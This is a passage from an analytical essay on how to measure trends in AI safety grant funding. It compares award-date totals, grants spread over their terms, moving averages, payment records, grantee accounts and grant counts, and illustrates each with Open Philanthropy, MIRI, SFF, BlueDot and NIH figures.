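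Clusters also affect the analysis's other main finding, that most technical funding went to "investment", such as evaluations and training, rather than direct work on safer systems. In 2024, this result depended mainly on the benchmark call. Adding the missing training grants would strengthen it, but a large part of FAR.AI's $12 million could count as direct work, which would weaken it. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker who replied disputed the distinction, arguing that evaluations can persuade people to put more effort into safeguards.

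### Why funding fell and then recovered

Open Philanthropy agrees that it spent too little on technical safety in this period. In its review, it calls the 2024 rate of spending "too slow" and gives two main reasons. It struggled to hire qualified senior staff and failed to find someone to lead the technical programme, and it was disappointed with the returns on its earlier technical grants. It also admits that it was slow to recognise how progress in AI was making such research more useful.

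The hiring problem fits Favaloro's account of too few grantmakers and too few projects ready for money. The disappointment, unlike those shortages, implies a low opinion of the research, so the low totals partly reflected a judgement about the value of technical safety work. The critics were right to see a change of attitude in the data, but they greatly overestimated its size.

The recovery followed a change in staff and outlook. Favaloro took over the programme in late 2024 with a new team, and early in 2025 Open Philanthropy ran an open call for at least $40 million in technical safety projects. Even without the late-2025 grants to Redwood and FAR.AI, technical funding in 2025 came to about $92 million, twice the 2024 figure.

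Clusters explain some of that increase as well. If the 2025 call paid out exactly $40 million, the remaining grants that year came to $52 million. The comparable figure for 2024, excluding its benchmark grants, is $21 million, so funding outside the calls and the two largest grants still grew about 2.5 times. Growth that large is hard to attribute to a few awards. It is consistent with the staffing explanation, but also with the funder's more favourable view of technical research. Staffing and the funder's view changed at about the same time, so the yearly totals can't separate their effects.

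## Spreading grants over the years they pay for

The spread totals so far mostly come from dividing grants into whole calendar years. Dividing by month is more accurate, because a grant awarded in October pays for only three months of that calendar year.

### The calculation

The analyst first looks up each grant's term, usually in the description on the grant's own page, and treats the award month as the first month of the term. Dividing the amount by the number of months gives a monthly sum. Adding up the monthly sums of all grants from January to December gives the year's spread total:

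spread total for a year = sum over all grants of (amount × months of the term in that year ÷ months in the whole term)

For example, Open Philanthropy's October 2017 grant to MIRI was $3.75 million over 36 months, or about $104,000 a month. Three of those months were in 2017, twelve each in 2018 and 2019, and nine in 2020. The table also shows the two-year grants of February 2019 and February 2020 spread the same way.

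| $ million | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 grant, spread | 0.31 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 grant, spread | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2020 grant, spread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.53 | 3.85 | 0.32 |
| **Spread total** | **0.31** | **1.25** | **2.47** | **5.79** | **3.96** | **0.32** |
| **Award-date total** | **3.75** | **0** | **2.65** | **7.70** | **0** | **0** |

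Both totals add up to $14.1 million over the six years, which is a useful check on the spreadsheet.

Spreading grants over the years they pay for removes the 2018 collapse and turns the 2019 jump from zero into a doubling. The 2020 peak remains but is lower. In 2021, the total falls to zero if grants are counted by award date, and by 32 percent if they are spread.

The spread series also has a false rise from 2017 to 2018, because it includes only three months of support in 2017. The table leaves out the $500,000 grant from 2016, which has no stated term and may have paid for some of MIRI's work in 2017.

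MIRI's reports of what it received provide a check on these figures. MIRI (2019) puts the 2018 payment from the 2017 grant at $1.25 million, the same as the spread total. For 2019 it expected about $2.31 million, 6 percent below the spread total, but that excludes the money Open Philanthropy added that November. For 2020 and 2021 together, MIRI expected an average of $4.38 million a year, compared with $4.88 million in the table. Most of that difference is the last nine months of the 2017 grant, which the table counts in 2020 although MIRI was due to receive the final payment in 2019. The 32 percent fall in 2021 is therefore less certain than it looks, because part of it depends on when the 2017 grant is assumed to have run out.

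### Missing terms and uneven costs

The method's main weakness is that many grants have no published term. An analyst who didn't find MIRI's announcement of the 2020 grant, for instance, would have to guess. The guess has a large effect on the totals:

| Assumed term of the 2020 grant | 2020 ($ million) | 2021 ($ million) | 2022 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 9.33 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two years (correct) | 5.79 | 3.96 | 0.32 |
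| Three years | 4.62 | 2.68 | 2.57 |

If the analyst assumes a one-year term, support falls by 92 percent in 2021, almost as steeply as in the award-date series. With a three-year term, MIRI still appears to have substantial support in 2022. The choice rarely matters for a small grant, but when a large grant has no stated term, it's best to publish the series with two or three plausible terms.

The grantee's budget can help narrow the range. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor in early 2026, but gives no term for either. MIRI spent $7.66 million in 2025, according to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, so the two gifts would cover about 20 months at that rate. But MIRI also had reserves and expects its finances to be very strong for the next few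 years, so it may well spend the new money over a longer period. The 20-month estimate is therefore better used as the short end of the range.

Even when a grant's term is published, its starting month is uncertain. If MIRI's 2020 grant began in May instead of February, $0.96 million moves from 2020 to 2022, and the fall in 2021 shrinks from 32 to 18 percent. Money added to a grant later causes a similar but smaller error. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to the grant it had awarded MIRI in February. The calculation above spreads this money from February. Spreading it from November would lower the 2019 total by about $0.18 million.

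An even split can also be wrong because the costs are uneven. Open Philanthropy described the $705,000 it gave BERI in November 2019 as a two-year grant, but the money covered one year of support for machine learning researchers and two years for CHAI. If half was for the researchers, 75 percent of the grant was for the first year. An even larger share of BERI's $1.1 million grant for CHAI's computing cluster was probably for its first months, because part of the grant was for buying equipment. When the description gives a breakdown like this, the analyst should use it instead of dividing evenly.

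### The first and last years

A spread series starts too low if the data begin after the funder did, because grants from before the first year are missing. Suppose a funder awards the same amount every year in three-year grants, at an even pace. In year k of the data, for k up to 3, the spread total is

(k − ½) ÷ 3

of its true value. It is 17 percent of the true value in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 83 percent in the third, and correct from the fourth. Perfectly steady support therefore appears to grow sixfold. With five-year grants, such as the two large ones to CHAI, the first year would capture only 10 percent and the series would be correct from the sixth year.

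The simplest remedy is to collect earlier grants but start the chart later. This isn't necessary if the funder made its first grants in the first year of the data. The slow rise is then real, because the grantees had little of the money at first.

The end of the series has the opposite problem, because the grants still to come are missing. If the funder above continues as before but the data stop in December, the next three years show 83, 50 and 17 percent of the true totals. A chart of past funding should therefore end with the last year for which the funder has posted all its awards. Totals for later years are still useful as a minimum, because they show how much the funder has already committed.

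### Decisions and available money

Spreading grants makes a real change in priorities appear later in the data. Suppose the same funder awards $3 million a year and stops at the end of a year. The award-date total drops to zero the next year, but the spread total is still $2.5 million, then $1.5 million, then $0.5 million. If the funder instead doubles its awards to $6 million a year, the spread total rises to only $3.5 million in the first year and doesn't reach $6 million until the fourth.

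Award dates are the right basis for studying what a funder decided and when, for example whether a change of staff altered its choices. To study how much money researchers had, or whether a topic could support more of them, an analyst should use totals that spread each grant over the years it pays for.

Showing each grant's yearly amount beside its full size also helps with decisions. GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, did this with Open Philanthropy's 2023 commitment of $300 million over three years, pointing out that the annual amount was less than it had received in 2021 or 2022. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $175 million for 2026. Counted in full at the award date, the new commitment is 42 percent smaller than the 2023 one, but it is 75 percent larger per year, and GiveWell correctly described it as an increase.

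### Conditional money

Some grants include money that the grantee will receive only if it meets certain conditions. Resolution's, for example, has a base of $108 million and a conditional part of $52 million. The base should be included in the series from the start, while the conditional part should be added when the funder releases it and spread over the rest of the term.

The next table assumes that Resolution's grant runs for four years from July 2026. The middle row also assumes that Coefficient Giving releases the full conditional amount in July 2027.

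| $ million | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base only | 13.5 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 13.5 |
| Conditional part added in July 2027 | 13.5 | 35.7 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 22.2 |
| Full $160 million from the start | 20.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |

Counting the full amount from the start overstates the 2026 figure by almost half, even if Resolution eventually gets all the money. Until the outcome is known, a chart can show the base as a solid line and the full amount as an upper limit. For a forecast, an analyst could weight the conditional part by its probability, so a 50 percent chance would add $26 million to the base. But a record of past funding should include only money the funder has firmly committed.

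The award-date series should likewise show $108 million in July 2026 and add any of the conditional $52 million in the month it is released. If hiring goes slowly and Coefficient Giving releases only part of that money, only that part should appear.

### Moving averages

A moving average smooths award-date totals without using grant terms. A three-year average, for instance, replaces each year's total with the average of that year and the two before it. The result equals the spread total if every grant runs for three years from January. The moving average treats all grants as if they had the same term, even when their terms differ.

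| MIRI, $ million | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread total | 0.31 | 1.25 | 2.47 | 5.79 | 3.96 | 0.32 |
| Two-year average | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.33 | 5.18 | 3.85 | 0 |
| Three-year average | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.13 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 2.57 |

The two-year average is close to the spread total in 2020 and 2021, when most of the money came from a two-year grant. But it falls by 29 percent in 2019, when MIRI's support nearly doubled, because it drops the 2017 grant a year too soon. The three-year average correctly rises in 2019, but it is 40 percent too low in 2020 and, at $2.57 million, eight times the spread total in 2022.

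Multi-year averages distort one-year grants the most. A $3 million grant for one year of work appears in a three-year average as $1 million in each of three years, so the topic still seems to have money after the project is over. Averages centred on the middle year also show part of a grant before the funder has awarded it.

Still, a moving average is sensible when the terms of most grants are missing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compiles figures on foreign aid, presents climate-related aid as two-year averages because large multi-year commitments make single years hard to compare. Readers can reproduce such an average exactly, whereas analysts who have to guess the terms may spread the same grants differently.

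Averaging and spreading both reduce the noise in a series, but they also make chance variation look more like a trend. In the earlier model of ten independent grants a year with σ = 1.5, a topic's yearly noise is 97 percent, and a three-year average lowers it to 56 percent. But each average shares two of its three years with the next, so neighbouring values have a correlation of about 0.67 even though the grants are independent. One unusually large grant raises three values in a row, which a reader may mistake for three separate signs of growth.

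A standard regression has the same problem because it treats each year as independent evidence, so its p-value for a trend in a smoothed series will usually be too low. An analyst who wants to test a trend should account for the correlation between years that share grants, or compare periods far enough apart that they share none.

### The funder's payments

Analysts can use tax returns to check whether an even split is close to what the funder paid. In the United States, private foundations file Form 990-PF, which lists the year's grant payments by recipient and, separately, grants approved for future payment. The form reports grants both as the foundation booked them and as it paid them in cash.

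In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures recorded $369.4 million in grants and paid $320.9 million, according to its *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*. Nearly all of the difference came from a $46.9 million increase in grants it had promised but not yet paid.

The list of payments includes three grantees with known terms. The middle column below shows the results of applying the monthly method to the grants with stated terms from July 2022 to June 2023.

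| Grantee | Spread amount ($ million) | Good Ventures' payment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| CHAI | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| MIT, AI and computing trends | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The even split works well for CHAI but is far off for MIT, where the payment would cover almost 22 months at the average rate. CSET's payment is well below the amount from spreading each grant over its stated term, but above the $14.6 million a year from dividing all of CSET's money evenly through 2025. This suggests that the stated terms overlap more than the payments did.

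The choice between booked amounts and payments can reverse a trend. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows that the foundation's total expenses fell by 11 percent in the year to June 2024, while its charitable payments rose by 12 percent. These totals cover all of the foundation's causes, and the expenses also include taxes and investment costs, so neither measures AI safety funding. An analyst has to pick out the AI safety payments one by one from the list of recipients.

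The list may also be incomplete for a given funder. Good Ventures' return lists only one payment to Redwood Research in the year to June 2023, $3 million for running a co-working space. It omits the $10.7 million in general support that Open Philanthropy awarded Redwood in August 2022, which probably went through another legal entity or came from another donor. So if a return lists no payment to a grantee, that is only weak evidence that the grantee received nothing.

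Where a field has good payment records, analysts can use them instead of the estimate. G-FINDER, an annual survey of research funding for neglected diseases, counts payments rather than promised funding. This avoids guessing how long each grant lasts, but a payment can still arrive well before the recipient spends it, as the MIT example suggests.

### The grantee's accounts

A grantee's spending is usually much smoother than its revenue, because nonprofits often book a multi-year promise as revenue all at once. For example, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes an anonymous gift of cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of it a year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025.

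The table uses MIRI's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The middle row divides the gift across years according to the donor's yearly limits.

| MIRI, $ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue as reported | 7.8 | 25.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Revenue with the gift spread | 7.8 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Spending | 7.7 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |

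From 2021 to 2022, reported revenue fell by 93 percent and spending by 22 percent. Spreading the gift removes much of the artificial drop in revenue, but revenue still falls by 65 percent. One reason is that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave MIRI another $4.4 million in 2021 with no stated term, and the table shows all of it in that year.

For this gift, following the donor's spending limits also works better than splitting the money evenly. An even monthly split of the $15.6 million from May 2021 to December 2025 would assign $3.3 million to each full year. That is a third more than MIRI was allowed to spend from the gift in 2022, 2023 or 2024, and too little for 2025.

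MIRI's audited accounts confirm that the limits worked as announced. MIRI lists time-restricted money separately and moves it to unrestricted funds when the restriction ends. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) shows that the restricted balance fell by exactly $2.5 million in 2023, from $11.1 million to $8.6 million. Its *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) shows the same drop in 2024. The balance then fell to zero in 2025. That last drop was $6.1 million, about $0.5 million more than the announced remainder. Another restricted gift or a different valuation of the cryptocurrency could explain the gap.

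Accounts like these already spread restricted gifts over the years, in the line for "net assets released from restrictions". The line doesn't show how to spread unrestricted gifts, which an organisation can spend or save as it likes.

Recipients don't always record a multi-year grant as revenue all at once. MIRI reported $7.63 million in contributions for 2020, slightly less than the Open Philanthropy grant it was awarded that year, so it must have recorded at least part of the grant in another year. US accounting rules would require this if a later payment depended on a condition, but the grant's published descriptions don't mention one. An analyst who assumes that recipients always record the full grant in the year it is awarded would spread revenue that the accounts have already divided between years.

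Definitions of revenue also differ between documents. MIRI's 2022 tax return lists revenue of $1.9 million, while its audited accounts list a loss of $0.5 million because they include the fall in the value of its investments. A series that switches from tax returns to audits can therefore change for reasons unrelated to donors. Contributions and grants are safer to compare than total revenue.

Even the year of a donation can be unclear. MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million in direct donations to its December 2025 fundraiser and later raised the figure to $1.8 million. Part of the increase was money that arrived in early 2026 but counted toward December under MIRI's accounting rules.

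Spending is the best measure of how much work an organisation paid for, but it includes money from all donors. Open Philanthropy's spread total for MIRI falls almost to zero in 2022, but MIRI still spent $5.3 million that year because it had reserves and the large gifts from 2021. The end of one funder's support is therefore weak evidence of how much research continued. An organisation with plenty of money may also spend less than planned because it can't find suitable staff.

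Accounts can also show changes of topic that don't appear in grant titles. From 2023 to 2025, MIRI's total spending rose by about 8 percent, but its research spending fell from $5.1 million to $1.8 million, while its outreach spending rose from $0.9 million to $3.8 million.

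## Counting grants instead of dollars

Analysts can count grants using only a list of them. Spreading a grant's dollars over time also requires its duration, which funders often don't publish. A count measures how often a funder chose to support a topic and weights every grant equally, so one very large grant can't create a boom or collapse in the trend.

In the invented example from the first section, the number of grants is 11, 10, 10 and 11 over the four years, while the award-date total swings from $8 million to $2 million and back. Support was steady, and the count reflects that. But if the funder had not renewed its large grant in year 4, the count would have been 10 instead of 11, even though the topic would have lost half its funding.

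Real grants differ even more in size. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes $143,000 in 2023 as the initial funding for Timaeus, which later became part of Resolution. A count gives that grant the same weight as Resolution's $160 million, about 1,100 times as much money. Counting grants can therefore show how many times funders thought this kind of research worth backing, but not how much research the money could buy.

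### Number and average size

The total and the count are related by an identity:

total = number of grants × mean grant size

A total can therefore grow because the funder makes more grants, or larger ones, or both. The change between two years splits exactly into two parts:

change in total = (change in number × average of the two mean sizes) + (change in mean size × average of the two numbers)

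The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 88 grants in 2025. In its main 2026 round, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, and the mean grant rose from $390,000 to $549,000. Of the $28.8 million increase, $12.7 million came from more grants and $16.1 million from a higher average size.

The total grew mainly because a second donor joined, which the split does not show. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round, and Dustin Moskovitz added $29.03 million in 2026. Tallinn gave $34.10 million that year, almost the same as the year before, so the growth is not evidence that he had become more interested in AI safety.

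Counts are also less noisy than dollar totals, and the difference grows as grant sizes become more unequal. A count is only as noisy as a dollar total would be if every grant were the same size. In the earlier probability model, with ten grants a year and σ = 1.5, the noise is 32 percent for the count and 97 percent for the dollar total.

Counting grants has less of an advantage over totaling dollars when grants arrive in batches, as they did after Open Philanthropy's 2024 call for benchmarks. For 100 grants, batching that raises the noise in the dollar total from 31 to 37 percent raises the noise in the count from 10 to 22 percent.

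### The median grant

Like the total, the mean grant size can rise a lot because of one large grant. The median, which is the middle value when grants are ranked by size, is better to report alongside the count. In the invented example, the mean falls from $0.73 million in year 1 to $0.2 million in year 2, while the median is $0.2 million in every year.

The median grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* is about $240,000. Open Philanthropy's 47 AI entries for 2022 have a median of $309,000, but their mean of $1.54 million is four times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. The two funders' typical grants were thus fairly similar in size, and most of the difference between their means comes from Open Philanthropy's few largest entries.

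The median grant can fall without anyone receiving less. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund had made another 33 grants of $30,000 each in 2025, its median would have dropped to $141,000, even though its total would have risen by 3 percent.

### Four funders in 2025

The November 2026 edition of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives both dollar amounts and grant counts for several funders. The table includes Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and Manifund, an open platform where donors and appointed "regrantors" fund projects.

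| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.76 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | 88 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $5.9 million | 144 | $41,000 |

Coefficient Giving gave 69 times as much money as Manifund but made only 1.6 times as many grants. Its average grant was 43 times as large.

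An earlier edition had 226 grants for Coefficient Giving and 234 for Manifund, so the two looked about equal by count. The newer Manifund figure counts distinct projects, while the older one probably counted some projects more than once, since several people can fund the same project on the platform. For example, the $143,000 for Timaeus came from four people, so it could reasonably count as one grant or four.

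All of the table's figures are approximate, because Coefficient Giving's two public lists are incomplete and still change. The 2025 grant count for its AI fund rose from 184 to 189 between editions. The other fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million in the autumn of 2026, apparently because the funder re-dated or reclassified some grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total is the amount it recommended, and $9.7 million of that depends on matching donations from others. The total also includes causes other than AI, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns only about 86 percent of the money to AI. The Schmidt figure is the announced size of one programme and excludes a second group of 21 projects with no published total. Manifund's figures come from its own platform data and are probably the most accurate.

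The digest doesn't give the number of 2025 grants for Longview Philanthropy, the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which together gave roughly $105 million. A count of the whole field would therefore include every small Manifund project but none of these three funders' grants.

When a list omits a few large grants, the count is off by much less than the total. By November, Coefficient Giving's two public lists showed 88 grants worth $287 million for 2026, without the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Adding those three raises the count by 3 percent and the total by about 84 percent. Small grants that appear late change the count more than the total. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2026 count went from 6 to 13 within two weeks when it added older grants to its database, but those grants were worth only about $0.4 million.

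### Entries that combine several grants

Most analysts count database rows, but one row can contain several grants. Redwood's four grants from 2021 share one row, and Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* puts two grants totaling $1.17 million into one entry. Combining grants this way lowers the count without changing the dollar total.

The $14.5 million entry for alignment projects in April 2022, which had 24 recipients, matters much more. It came from an Open Philanthropy call for proposals of up to $1 million each over up to two years. The next table compares the year's AI grants with that entry counted as one grant and as 24 equal grants.

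| AI grants in 2022 | One entry | 24 equal grants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 47 | 70 |
| Mean size | $1.54 million | $1.03 million |
| Median size | $309,000 | $602,000 |
| Total | $72.3 million | $72.3 million |

Splitting the entry raises the count by 49 percent, lowers the mean by a third, and nearly doubles the median. The new median is a rough estimate because the 24 grants were surely not all the same size, but the true median probably rises too, since the average project in the call received more than the typical grant that year.

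The list of recipients later changed too. After an update in March 2024, Open Philanthropy listed 23 recipients and a total of $15.7 million. By May 2025 the list was back to 24, with four new names in place of four original ones. The award date was still April 2022. An analyst who combined the names from all three versions would count 28 recipients.

### Regrants and calls for small projects

A regrant is a grant that an intermediary pays out of money from another funder. The same money can then appear as one grant to the intermediary and many grants from it. FAR.AI's page *Grantmaking* lists four research grants from the $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it for regranting. Someone who counts the original grant and the regrants gets five grants and counts part of the money twice.

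The level at which grants are counted also affects the apparent topic trends. Three of FAR.AI's four projects study how AI systems fail under attack, for instance through jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data. A downstream count includes these as three choices in favour of robustness research, while an upstream count includes only Open Philanthropy's choice to trust FAR.AI with the selection.

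OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a similar case, a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's money, or enough for 12 of its 60 projects. But OpenAI did not choose any projects. It says it created no new selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could afford. An analyst should therefore count one grant when studying OpenAI's priorities, and all 60 projects when studying which research topics won support.

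All 60 awards became public on the same day in February 2026. The government expected a second round that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The fund's grant count may therefore drop from 60 to zero because of its schedule.

Databases that combine records from many funders are especially likely to count both levels. Manifund runs one called Trace, whose sources include Coefficient Giving, BlueDot Impact and the UK institute. Trace can also undercount grants. It has 49 records for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which reports more than 150 grants, because it records most of the fund's money only as a lump estimate.

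BlueDot is the most extreme case. Coefficient Giving gave it a single $25.6 million grant in 2025. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, some of them for biosecurity. It made all but 27 of these in 2026, when its average grant was about $7,300. By number of grants, BlueDot would appear 14 times as active as Coefficient Giving does in its public lists for 2026, and a chart counting all grants in the field would show a very large increase.

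In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also handed its career transition grant programme to BlueDot. New awards now add to BlueDot's grant count instead of Coefficient Giving's, even if the same kind of people receive them.

A call for small proposals can have much the same effect without an intermediary. The grantmaking.ai initiative distributed $1 million to 33 projects in 2026. The number of projects equals 14 percent of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant count, but the money equals only 0.2 percent of its 2025 grant dollars.

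### Paying up front at the National Institutes of Health

Grant counts can also shift because a funder changes how it pays for grants. The clearest example is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. In 2025, it spent slightly more than in 2024 but made noticeably fewer awards.

NIH projects often run for four or five years. The agency used to fund most of them one year at a time and renew them annually without a new competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). In 2025, the NIH began paying for more of them in full at the start. Act for NIH (2026), an advocacy group, gives the example that $2 million can fund either one year of four projects or all four years of one.

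According to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026), the number of awards fell by 6.2 percent, from 59,063 to 55,394, while the money rose by 0.4 percent, so the mean award grew by about 7 percent. New and competitively renewed research project grants fell by 20.5 percent, from 10,265 to 8,161. NIH thinks the change was probably due in part to paying more grants up front.

A rough calculation suggests that the increase in up-front funding explains between 44 and 65 percent of the fall in the number of awards. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the association of US medical schools, estimates that up-front funding for competitive research project grants rose from $964 million to $2.1 billion. If the grants behind the increase run for two years, paying for them annually would have freed enough money for about 900 more awards of average size. If they run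 for four years, it would have freed enough for about 1,400.

The effect on counts also changes over time. Suppose an agency spends 400 units a year and starts 100 four-year projects annually, each costing one unit a year. It then starts paying for all new projects up front, on the same budget.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grants | 100 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
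| All awards, including yearly renewals | 400 | 325 | 250 | 175 | 100 | 100 |
| Projects under way | 400 | 325 | 275 | 250 | 250 | 400 |

The number of new grants collapses and then recovers. The number of awards falls by 75 percent and stays there, because projects no longer need a yearly renewal. Only the last row shows how much research is going on, and it falls for several years. Applicants therefore have a worse chance during the change, even though the agency spends as much as before, so the drop in new grants is only partly an accounting effect.

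NIH's 2026 figures loosely fit this pattern. AAMC reports that the total number of grants fell again, from about 58,500 to 56,600, while competitive grants recovered from 19 percent below their 2024 level to 2 percent below it. But only about a quarter of competitive research project grants had up-front funding in 2025, and there were other disruptions. For example, the Congressional Research Service reports that the government had terminated 1,392 NIH grants by April 2026.

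Grant counts by topic are easy to misread when a funder is making fewer grants overall. *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025 than in past years* (Mesa, 2025) compared new grants with the average of the previous nine years. New and renewed research project grants in all fields fell by 26 percent between 2023 and 2025, so a large part of the neuroscience drop probably reflected an agency-wide decline. Neuroscience's share of all new grants would be better evidence of a change in priorities than the count alone.

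If an AI safety funder replaces ten one-year grants, renewed annually, with ten three-year grants, its yearly grant counts change from 10, 10, 10 to 10, 0, 0, even if it supports the same amount of work.

### Counting grantees or larger grants

Counting distinct grantees removes some of these problems. Redwood counts once in 2021, whether a list divides its money into one entry, two or four. Supplements and split payments to the same organisation don't raise the count either. Longer grants don't create empty years if the analyst counts every grantee whose grant is still running, but this requires knowing how long each grant lasts. The drawback is that a funder's additional grants to an organisation in the same year are not counted.

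The analyst also has to decide who the grantee is. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 88 recommendations in 2025 to 86 organisations, two of which appear twice. But the money went to 66 receiving charities, because some charities accept grants for other people's projects. One of them, Ashgro, received seven of the grants and half of another. For a topic series, the 86 organisations are the better unit, since Ashgro's projects share an administrator but otherwise have little in common.

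Analysts still need to process combined entries manually. The database has no organisation name for the $14.5 million entry, so the analyst must copy the recipients from its page. One of them, David Bau of Northeastern University, also received a separate grant of $562,128 in November 2022, so the analyst should count him only once that year.

Setting a minimum grant size keeps small grants from dominating the count. A $100,000 minimum excludes all 1,181 of BlueDot's "rapid grants", which are capped at $20,000. It also excludes 18 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 88 grants for 2025, but only 3 percent of the money. A $500,000 minimum leaves 25 of the fund's grants, which account for 66 percent of the money.

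The limit should apply to the amount per year when the grant's length is known. Otherwise a grantee on $60,000 a year passes the $100,000 limit just by getting a two-year grant. The right limit also depends on the topic. Independent researchers may need less than $100,000 a year, so a limit that excludes only noise from a policy series could exclude much of the work from a series on alignment theory.

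## Removing, capping and resampling grants to test a trend

Analysts can also measure a trend in dollars and test how much it depends on a few large grants by removing or capping those grants, or by resampling grants at random, and then recalculating the trend. Open Philanthropy's 2022 AI grants are convenient for comparing these methods because a list of the individual entries is available.

### The 2022 list

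The list is a filtered spreadsheet copy of the grants database, with 47 rows for 2022 under the AI label. It leaves out AI safety grants under other labels and any that Open Philanthropy posted after the copy was made. The rows total $72.3 million, and the three largest make up 53 percent of that.

| Row | Amount in the copy | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment projects, 24 recipients | $14,459,002 | up to 2 years |
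| MIT, AI trends | $13,277,348 | 4 years |
| Redwood Research | $10,700,000 | 18 months |
| Center for AI Safety | $5,160,000 | – |
| Center for a New American Security | $4,816,710 | 3 years |

All five amounts match the funder's published pages, including Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* and *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. The amount for the alignment projects later rose, as did one other. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists $5,149,398 after an update in April 2024. The two revisions add 3 percent to the year's total, but the calculations here use the original amounts.

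Testing a trend also requires data from neighbouring years, for which only some of the grants are known. The 2023 total was $46 million in the survey of funders, which may have selected grants somewhat differently. Five known grants that year went to Epoch AI ($6.9 million), Redwood ($5.3 million), the Center for AI Safety ($4.0 million), MIT ($2.9 million) and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group ($2.6 million). In 2021, CSET received $38.9 million and $8 million, CHAI $12.0 million and Redwood $9.4 million. If the other 2021 grants came to $12 million, with none above $5 million, the 2021 total was $80.3 million.

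### Leave-one-out

The analyst removes each grant in turn and recalculates the result. Removing the grant for alignment projects lowers the 2022 total by 20 percent, compared with 18 percent for the MIT grant and 15 percent for the Redwood grant. The next two grants account for 7 percent each, and each of the other 42 accounts for less than 4 percent.

The total fell by 36 percent from 2022 to 2023, and no single grant explains the fall. Removing the largest 2022 grant reduces it to 20 percent, and removing Epoch AI's 2023 grant increases it to 46 percent. The 10 percent fall from 2021 to 2022, however, depends on Good Ventures' August 2021 grant to CSET. Without that grant, the total rises by 75 percent instead.

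As with the 2024 benchmark call, the test can miss a trend that depends on several grants together.

### The fewest grants that reverse a trend

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) ask how little of the data an analyst could drop to reverse a study's conclusion. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, dropping one of about 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Dropping 15 households made the result statistically significant in the opposite direction.

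Trying every subset is usually impractical. There are over a billion ways to drop four observations out of 400, and testing them all at one second each would take 33 years. Broderick and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They give every observation a weight of 1, calculate how fast the result changes as each weight falls, and add up the effects of the most influential observations.

Yearly totals don't need the approximation. The change between two years is

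change = sum of the later year's grants − sum of the earlier year's grants

Removing a grant changes the difference between two years' totals by exactly the grant's amount, whichever other grants the analyst has removed. The analyst can therefore find the smallest set of grants that reverses a fall by removing the earlier year's grants, largest first, until the later year's total is higher.

From 2022 to 2023, the total fell by $26.3 million. The two largest rows of 2022 add up to $27.7 million, so removing two of the 47 rows turns the fall into a rise of 3 percent. But one of those rows combines awards to 24 recipients. If those awards are about the same size and each counts separately, reversing the fall requires removing three grants: those to MIT, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety.

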